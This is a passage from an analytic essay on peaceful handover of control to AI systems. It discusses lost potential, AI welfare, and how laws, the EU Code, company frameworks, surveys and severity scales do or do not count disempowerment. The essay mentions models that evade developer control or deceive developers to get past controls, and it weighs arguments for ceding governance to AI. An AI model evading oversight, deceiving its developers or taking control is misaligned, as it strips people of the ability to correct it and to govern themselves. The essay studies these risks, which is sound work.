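The size of the shortfall also depends on the moral view. In one illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill give common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001 on a view with no upper limit on value and 0.8 on two views that have one. They argue that most views with a limit are demanding in other ways. For example, some imply that a tiny proportion of bad things in an enormous civilisation would cancel most of its value. Even so, the claim that a pleasant handover would waste nearly everything is mainly about ethics, and someone could reject it without disagreeing about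 what AI systems would do.

A small fraction of the best feasible value can still be a great deal. In the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against thinking of such futures as barren, because their joy and freedom would be real and could far exceed anything people have today. A reader there objects that, by the essays' own reasoning, society will probably miss the best futures anyway and should pursue dependable improvements instead. Moorhouse hopes that both aims recommend similar actions, such as preventing a few people from gaining too much power. But the two aims could conflict over a handover, because a certain rise from 6 to 8 is a dependable improvement that people who want to reach 10 may have to turn down.

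Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) adds that great futures could be likely even if few possible futures are great. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. In the example, r could be high if people who kept control tried to find out what a better society would be like and then worked towards it. It would be much lower if they mostly used their control to compete with one another.

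MacAskill classes permanent disempowerment with extinction as a near-total loss of value. But he and Moorhouse allow in a footnote that a society run by AI systems could be nearly as good as possible if the systems held the right moral view and acted on it. On their scale, a handover could therefore lose almost all of the future's value or almost none of it. MacAskill also leaves aside whether a great future must be reached through a just or legitimate process, and many people would object to a handover on those grounds even if it went well.

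### A worse future that harms nobody

Suppose that people two centuries from now would have had a welfare level of 10 if humans had kept control, and that those living under the handover are at 8. A handover would change where people worked, whom they met and when they had children, so after a few generations the population would consist of different individuals. The people at 8 would never have existed without the handover, so on the counterfactual account it's hard to say that the handover harmed them, even though their welfare is 2 points lower than that of the people who would have lived instead. Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons*.

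The same difficulty arises with population size. If AI systems keep the population at eight billion when humans in control would have settled other planets, many billions of good lives never happen. That may be a terrible waste, but nobody is worse off, because the people who would have lived those lives never exist.

Lost potential therefore mostly means a worse total, and only partly means harm to anyone. A statistics office could easily confuse the two by comparing average satisfaction in 2226 with a projection for the same year under human control and reporting a loss of 2 points per person, although no person had lost anything. The comparison would still be useful to someone choosing between the two futures today.

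People alive at the time of the handover can be harmed in the ordinary way if they would have lived to enjoy the improvement. They might also lose something they care about. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees humanity's future as a vast project shared across generations that includes the search for knowledge and the hope for a more just society. On that view, breaking off the project could be bad even if every later life were pleasant. Whether a handover would break it off depends partly on whether AI systems would continue it and whether people would still have a part in it.

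### When AI systems count too

The totals so far have included only humans, but neither Bostrom nor Ord restricts humanity's potential to our species. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord explaining that his definition is not meant to exclude "successors to Homo sapiens". An asteroid that killed all complex life would end any hope of a valuable future, but after a handover, AI systems might build a flourishing civilisation, and their welfare might be part of its value.

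Some writers argue that a peaceful loss of human power, unlike a violent takeover, need not be bad. They concede that killing or impoverishing people would be terrible. But if AI systems have complex preferences, and welfare consists in satisfying preferences, then what happens to the systems matters too. These writers compare AI systems to children, whom we allow to grow up, acquire rights and eventually run the world. They see no good reason to refuse AI systems the same freedom merely because they are made of different material. They also point out that we would be horrified if parents genetically engineered their children to want only to serve them.

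The comparison with children is a stronger argument for giving AI systems some freedom than for handing control to them. When parents grow old, younger humans take over, so each generation has a period in control. A permanent handover to AI systems would deny that to all later generations of humans.

It is also possible that AI systems have no welfare. Bostrom describes an extremely wealthy future in which machines without consciousness have replaced biological minds, arguably leaving nobody to enjoy the wealth. Supporters of AI freedom reply that consciousness seems widespread among animals and may come with the abilities that any capable agent needs, such as perception and long-term planning. That is a reason to take AI welfare seriously, though it's far from proof. Someone who measures welfare by satisfied preferences could include systems that feel nothing, but would then have to explain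 why satisfying such a system's preferences is good for it.

Even conscious AI systems might have aims that are worthless, or that most people would consider worthless. Supporters answer that nobody knows what the systems will value, so their civilisation is as likely to be better than ours as worse. But not knowing doesn't make the two outcomes equally likely. We have at least some reason to expect other people to care about friendship, knowledge and the relief of suffering, whereas an AI system's aims would depend on its training. Moorhouse describes a related disagreement between people who think a great future must have recognisably human values and those who hope for a "worthy successor" that may be radically different from us.

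Suppose, though, that AI systems do have welfare and that we can measure it on the same scale as ours. In the version of the example that gives having a say a weight of 0.3, the handover lowers each person's welfare by 0.8 points compared with keeping control, or 6.4 billion points for eight billion people. If being in charge raises the welfare of each of ten billion AI systems by 1 point, they gain 10 billion points. The total is then 3.6 billion points higher, but every human is still worse off. The systems' gain doesn't compensate the people who lost, any more than a thief's enjoyment of a stolen car compensates its owner. Someone might conclude that the handover was better overall, but it would still have harmed people.

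The total also depends heavily on the number of AI systems. With ten billion of them, their expected gain outweighs the human loss only if the chance that they have welfare is above 64 per cent. With a hundred billion, the chance only has to be above 6.4 per cent. Software is easy to copy, so a developer could change the result by running more copies, though it isn't clear whether a thousand copies of one system should count as a thousand individuals.

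If the AI systems would exist only after a handover, their lives add to the population but don't benefit anyone who would have existed anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe several ways of valuing such additions. On the total view, which adds up everyone's welfare, ten billion systems with a welfare of 5 each add 50 billion points. On a critical-level view, the value a life adds is its welfare minus some positive critical level. If that level is 6, the same systems reduce the total by 10 billion points.

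AI systems could be protected from mistreatment, or have the right to refuse work, without being given power to govern people. But full political rights could lead to a handover of control. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if digital beings could vote, they would soon outnumber human voters and control most of society. Some people would see that as ordinary majority rule with a larger electorate, but on the view that human values are distinctively important, almost everything worthwhile could be lost.

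### Choosing a handover

In its profile of gradual disempowerment, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours contrasts two ways humanity could lose control. Humanity might one day be happy to cede the future to AI systems it considered worthy descendants. Or it might hand over control unintentionally, in a way few people would endorse, and leave the future to systems without conscious experience or to fiercely competing digital agents.

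If potential means the value that the future could contain, whether people chose a handover deliberately or drifted into it matters mainly as evidence of how good the outcome will be. People who have thought carefully about a handover are more likely to notice its flaws, but they can still be wrong, and an unintended handover could turn out well by luck. According to the EA Forum's entry on dystopias, Ord recognises "desired" dystopias, which most of the people living in them want. Under this definition of potential, neither a referendum beforehand nor contentment afterwards can settle whether people have thrown away their potential.

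If potential means people's power to shape their future, choosing a handover is one way of using it. Someone who spends her savings on a house has less money, but we wouldn't usually say she has lost it. Someone whose bank gradually drains her account through unnoticed charges has lost her money, even if the bank spends it on a house she likes. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario resembles the bank charges, because nobody decides on the overall result.

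The comparison with savings is weaker when the handover is permanent, because the people alive at the time can agree to give up their own share in decisions, but they can't ask later generations, who would lose theirs too. Every generation makes some choices that later ones can't undo, such as building cities or letting species die out. A permanent handover is more extreme because it removes later generations' power over nearly all collective decisions at once, including whether to continue the arrangement.

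MacAskill suggests an intermediate goal he calls "viatopia", a state in which society can guide itself towards the best futures without yet knowing what they are. The risk of catastrophe would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions through careful reflection. Such a society might eventually decide to let AI systems govern it, and that decision would be easier to regard as a use of its potential. But a society still unsure what it wanted would have good reason to make any handover temporary, so that people born later could decide whether to renew it.

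## What laws, safety frameworks and surveys count as harm

California and New York require the largest AI developers to plan for "catastrophic risk". Both states define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. California's law, SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027.

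The harm must also arise from "a single incident" in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft; or evades the control of its developer or user. These laws therefore treat loss of control as a possible cause of harm, not as a harm in itself.

The handover in the invented example does not come close to meeting this definition. Nobody dies, and the systems have not evaded anyone's control if developers and users willingly gave them their powers. Neither a share in collective decisions nor a job is property. Both laws also exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so the risks of the federal government lawfully transferring its decisions to AI systems would probably fall outside the definition even if people died.

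A slow process could cause many deaths without meeting the threshold either. Suppose AI systems that had escaped their operators' control caused 100 unrelated accidents over ten years, each killing five people. The total would be 500 deaths, but no single incident would come near the threshold.

Developers' reporting duties are somewhat wider. They must report any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, however few people it affects. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This second duty applies even if nobody is hurt, but it is still based on the danger of mass casualties or damage.

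California's emergency services office must summarize these incidents every year from 2027, and New York's new AI office must do the same from 2028. If humans handed control to AI and it went well, the summaries could show no incidents for decades.

It makes sense to write a disaster law this way because courts can count deaths and estimate damage. It would be hard to prove that a society had lost control of its decisions, and harder still to prove which developer was responsible. But the absence of recorded harm under these laws is not evidence that people are still in control.

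### Systemic risk in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act has a broader definition. A systemic risk is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on those models. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so a slow process could meet it.

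Developers can voluntarily follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help them comply with the Act. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch responsible-AI organisation, the Code's examples of risks include harm to democratic processes. If people still voted but their votes changed little, as in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, it would be hard to deny that the democratic process had been harmed. Of the laws considered here, the EU's therefore comes closest to treating the loss of a collective say as a harm in itself.

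However, each developer assesses the risks of its own model. Suppose 30 companies each supply the AI systems that make decisions in a different 3 per cent of government offices. Together they cover 90 per cent of offices, but each company could truthfully report that its own model makes no decisions in 97 per cent of them.

Loss of control is also one of four specified risks that developers must always assess under the Code, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Code defines it as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition doesn't mention injury or damage, and people could lose the ability gradually.

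It also doesn't specify which humans must keep the ability. After the handover, citizens can't direct or shut down the systems that govern them. If a few engineers at the company that built the systems still can, a developer might argue that nobody has lost control of the model. Control is relative to who holds it, as Chin and colleagues point out, so a definition meant for one model and its operators doesn't easily extend to a whole society.

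The Code is not alone in leaving such questions open. In the *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, collect definitions from several other documents. They include the International AI Safety Report, a RAND report on emergency preparedness, a statement that AI experts signed in Shanghai in 2025, and a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The definitions give different results for the handover:

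| Definition from | Loss of control means that | Does the handover qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Humans can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Yes, unless it is enough that some engineers still can |
| International AI Safety Report | AI operates outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | Yes, with the same exception |
| Shanghai statement | AI operates outside anyone's control and poses catastrophic and existential risks | Only if the systems might fail, or if permanent loss of control is itself a catastrophe |
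| RAND | Oversight fails to constrain AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences | Probably not, if people intended the handover and it goes well |
| Senate bill | AI disobeys its designers or operators, subverts oversight, or is harmfully unpredictable | No, if the systems do what their designers intended |

The first two definitions describe a situation, and someone who uses them still has to decide whether it is bad. The Shanghai and RAND definitions include the danger, which makes a benign loss of control almost a contradiction. The Senate bill is mostly about disobedience. It would cover an AI system that broke its operator's rules in a trivial way, but not one that carried out instructions to take over a government.

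### Company frameworks

AI companies' own safety frameworks use higher thresholds than the state laws. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. Later versions may differ because companies revise these documents often.

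OpenAI's framework leaves some room for slow processes. One of its criteria for tracking a risk closely is that the harm would be either instantaneous or irremediable, and a permanent handover of control is irremediable. But the harm must also be severe, and a handover that kills nobody and makes people richer does not meet that criterion. The framework also tracks AI systems' ability to improve themselves, partly because very fast progress could make them harder to control, so it again treats loss of control as a route to harm.

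Google DeepMind's framework is similar. Stix and colleagues report that the company has committed to assessing capabilities that could help AI systems "undermine human control". A system that undermines control works against the people who oversee it, so the phrase doesn't fit a system given its powers by a government or a firm's directors, even if nobody could take those powers back.

A company could therefore meet every threshold in its framework while its customers, one contract at a time, replaced human decisions throughout a country. It would be a lot to ask one developer to prevent this, since its customers could buy from a competitor. But if developers' frameworks and state laws both leave out the overall result, it isn't clear who would count it.

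### What expert surveys ask

Surveys of AI researchers mention disempowerment, but usually in the same question as extinction. For the best-known survey, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. In one question, it asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was about 16 per cent.

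These figures cover both extinction and disempowerment, although they are often reported as the chance that AI will kill everyone. Someone who answers 10 per cent might think that extinction has a 9 per cent chance and disempowerment 1 per cent, or the reverse. The survey can't distinguish between these beliefs, although they would call for different precautions.

The word "similarly" also leaves respondents to judge how bad a handover would be. Suppose two researchers agree that extinction has a 2 per cent chance and a permanent, prosperous handover an 8 per cent chance. One thinks such a handover would be about as bad as extinction, so she answers 10 per cent, while the other thinks it would be fairly pleasant, so he answers 2 per cent. Their answers differ only because their values do, and the average of 6 per cent is not either researcher's estimate of any outcome. A rise in the average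 over several years could likewise mean that researchers had become more worried about benign handovers without thinking either outcome more likely.

Another group of respondents estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10 per cent, twice as high as the first group's, even though inability to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause that outcome. Because the groups were different, the answers don't show that anyone contradicted themselves. But the difference suggests that the wording has a large effect, and perhaps that mentioning control makes people think of disempowerment.

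A survey could avoid most of these problems by asking separately about extinction and permanent disempowerment, and then how bad each would be. Respondents would also need to know whether "severe" refers to how much power people lose or to how badly they live afterwards.

### Scales of severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues propose grading losses of control by their severity and persistence. Severity depends on how many people an event affects and how much it affects them. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the event's "harm trajectory", which means stopping both the AI system and the harmful process it has started. They compare this to stopping a row of falling dominoes partway, without standing the fallen ones up again.

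They use economic damage as a proxy for both, and convert it to a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

Damage of $1 scores 0 and damage of $550 trillion scores 100. Because the scale is logarithmic, doubling the damage adds only about 2 points. An event that costs $10 billion scores about 68, and one that costs $20 billion scores about 70.

The scale has three categories. *Deviation* covers events that are easy to contain and cause less than about $1.4 billion in damage (a score of 62). This inflation-adjusted figure comes from a US government assessment of which events are serious enough to matter nationally. *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage but can be contained, perhaps at great cost. *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be.

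Severity and persistence are different concepts. A week-long blackout could be severe but brief, while a minor fault might be impossible to remove. But Stix and colleagues use the same damage estimate to score both, because the scenarios they plot rarely contain enough detail to estimate persistence separately. The two scores are therefore always equal, so the second adds no information. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that economic impact may not be a perfect proxy.

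The proxy can give a very different result from the definition, as the handover shows. If the economy grows, there is no damage to enter in the formula, so the handover belongs at the bottom of both scales, even though nobody can reverse it, which might suggest a persistence score near 100. Replacing economic damage with lost wellbeing, an alternative Stix and colleagues mention, wouldn't help, because life satisfaction rises from 6 to 8.

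The scale's upper boundary is existential catastrophe, which its designers describe as the point at which humanity loses control over its future "in an absolute sense". That sounds much like the handover. However, they exclude human disempowerment as too uncertain, and they also leave out positive outcomes. A government that used the scale for all losses of control would be applying it to cases its designers excluded.

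### Tracking disempowerment directly

Instead of waiting for damage, governments could measure how much influence people still have. Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators for each part of society they discuss:

| Area | Suggested indicators |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's and AI's shares of national output; the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes; spending by AI systems without supervision |
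| Culture | The proportion of widely consumed content that AI mainly creates; the number and depth of people's relationships with AI |
| Government | The complexity of legislation; AI's role in courts, policymaking and security; how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes |

They also want to track how these areas affect one another, for example through AI systems' role in lobbying. They admit that measurement is difficult because social systems often lack an outside standard for how well they serve people.

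Labour's share has the best data, since countries already estimate it in their national accounts. In the United States, it had drifted down from its level around 2000 long before AI did much paid work, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI was the cause. National accounts have no separate category for AI's share, so AI systems' earnings appear mainly as profits of the companies that own them.

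Researchers can also estimate the complexity of legislation from its length and vocabulary, though laws were already hard to read before AI helped write any. Sharma and colleagues' ratings of Claude conversations give some evidence of influence on individual judgement, but there is much less data on who actually makes decisions in a company or ministry. A bill to strengthen the RAISE Act might help a little, because it would require developers to submit quarterly reports on research run by AI, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

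Figures for AI adoption are the easiest to find, but the forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that they may not measure disempowerment at all. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they might be better able to build what they wanted, and many people would welcome the change. The same rise in adoption could also mean that nobody understood the software any more.

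PYMNTS, a business news outlet, found in a survey that 89 per cent of enterprises use AI agents, which can carry out tasks by themselves, but 78 per cent would limit agents to reading company directories. Many companies seem not to trust agents with much yet, so the adoption figure alone could give an exaggerated impression of how much they have handed over.

The forum post proposes evidence that could help interpret adoption figures. Researchers could interview users, ask people whether they feel disempowered, or test how well people predict what a system will do. On this view, an artist who can realise a particular vision has more power than one who types prompts and picks the best result. Researchers could also use formal power metrics, although the post warns that someone with a remote control for the universe isn't very powerful if they don't know what the buttons do.

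The post's most practical suggestion is a test for rubber-stamping. If officials approve 98 per cent of an AI system's recommendations on welfare claims, the recommendations may be good, or the officials may not be reading them. An auditor could slip in 100 recommendations with errors that the officials ought to notice. Rejecting 90 would show that they are checking the recommendations, but if they reject only 3, the system is in effect making the decisions. A commenter points out that such a test can still miss institutional failures, such as officials who notice an error but fear the legal consequences of acting on it.

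These methods would be more useful in the lead-up to a handover than after it. Once AI systems make all the collective decisions, an auditor has no officials to test, because none are left to approve anything. People may predict a steady AI government very accurately and report that they feel free, while having no influence on it. The people in Iain Banks's *Culture* novels live well among machines they have no power over, and would probably tell an interviewer they were content. Another commenter asks whether they are empowered, or pets, or both.

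### An agency scale from 0 to 1

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a preprint from October 2026, defines permanent human disempowerment as the permanent loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term path, along with any realistic way to restore it. The preprint counts this as an existential outcome if it drastically curtails humanity's potential, even if people survive and prosper. The definition doesn't require an acute disaster, so a slow and peaceful process can meet it.

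The scale runs from 0, where people have no meaningful agency, to 1, where they have strong, effective influence. To score well, people need to be able to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates, but they don't have to supervise every action. This is close to Pettit's idea of virtual control.

Sienicki and Sienicki give no rule for placing the invented example on this scale, though dividing people's share in collective decisions by 10 would give 0.5 today and 0 after the handover. They call the scale an orientation, not a calibrated measure, and leave open how influence is distributed. A country where everyone has a moderate say and one where a small elite decides nearly everything might both score 0.5. Nobody has yet collected data on the scale, and doing so would require settling such questions first.

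The preprint's more useful contribution is to separate how much influence people have now from the chance that they will lose it permanently. A country at 0.2 that can cancel its AI contracts next year may be in less danger than a country at 0.5 that is about to sign one it can never cancel. A statistics office would therefore need a figure for each, and the second would require evidence about whether people could take decisions back. For example, a few offices could return to human decision-making for a month to test whether they could still do the work.

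Sienicki and Sienicki also show where a peaceful handover belongs in an estimate of overall risk:

total risk = chance of a catastrophe × chance that it leads to a permanent existential outcome + chance of such an outcome without a catastrophe

Suppose a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of happening and, if it happens, a one in five chance of leading to a permanent existential outcome. The existential risk from catastrophe is then 2 per cent. If there is also a 5 per cent chance of a permanent loss of agency without any catastrophe, the total existential risk is 7 per cent. A government that monitored only disasters would report 2 per cent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that to leave out the other 5 per cent, it would have to assume explicitly that the chance of losing agency without a catastrophe was zero.
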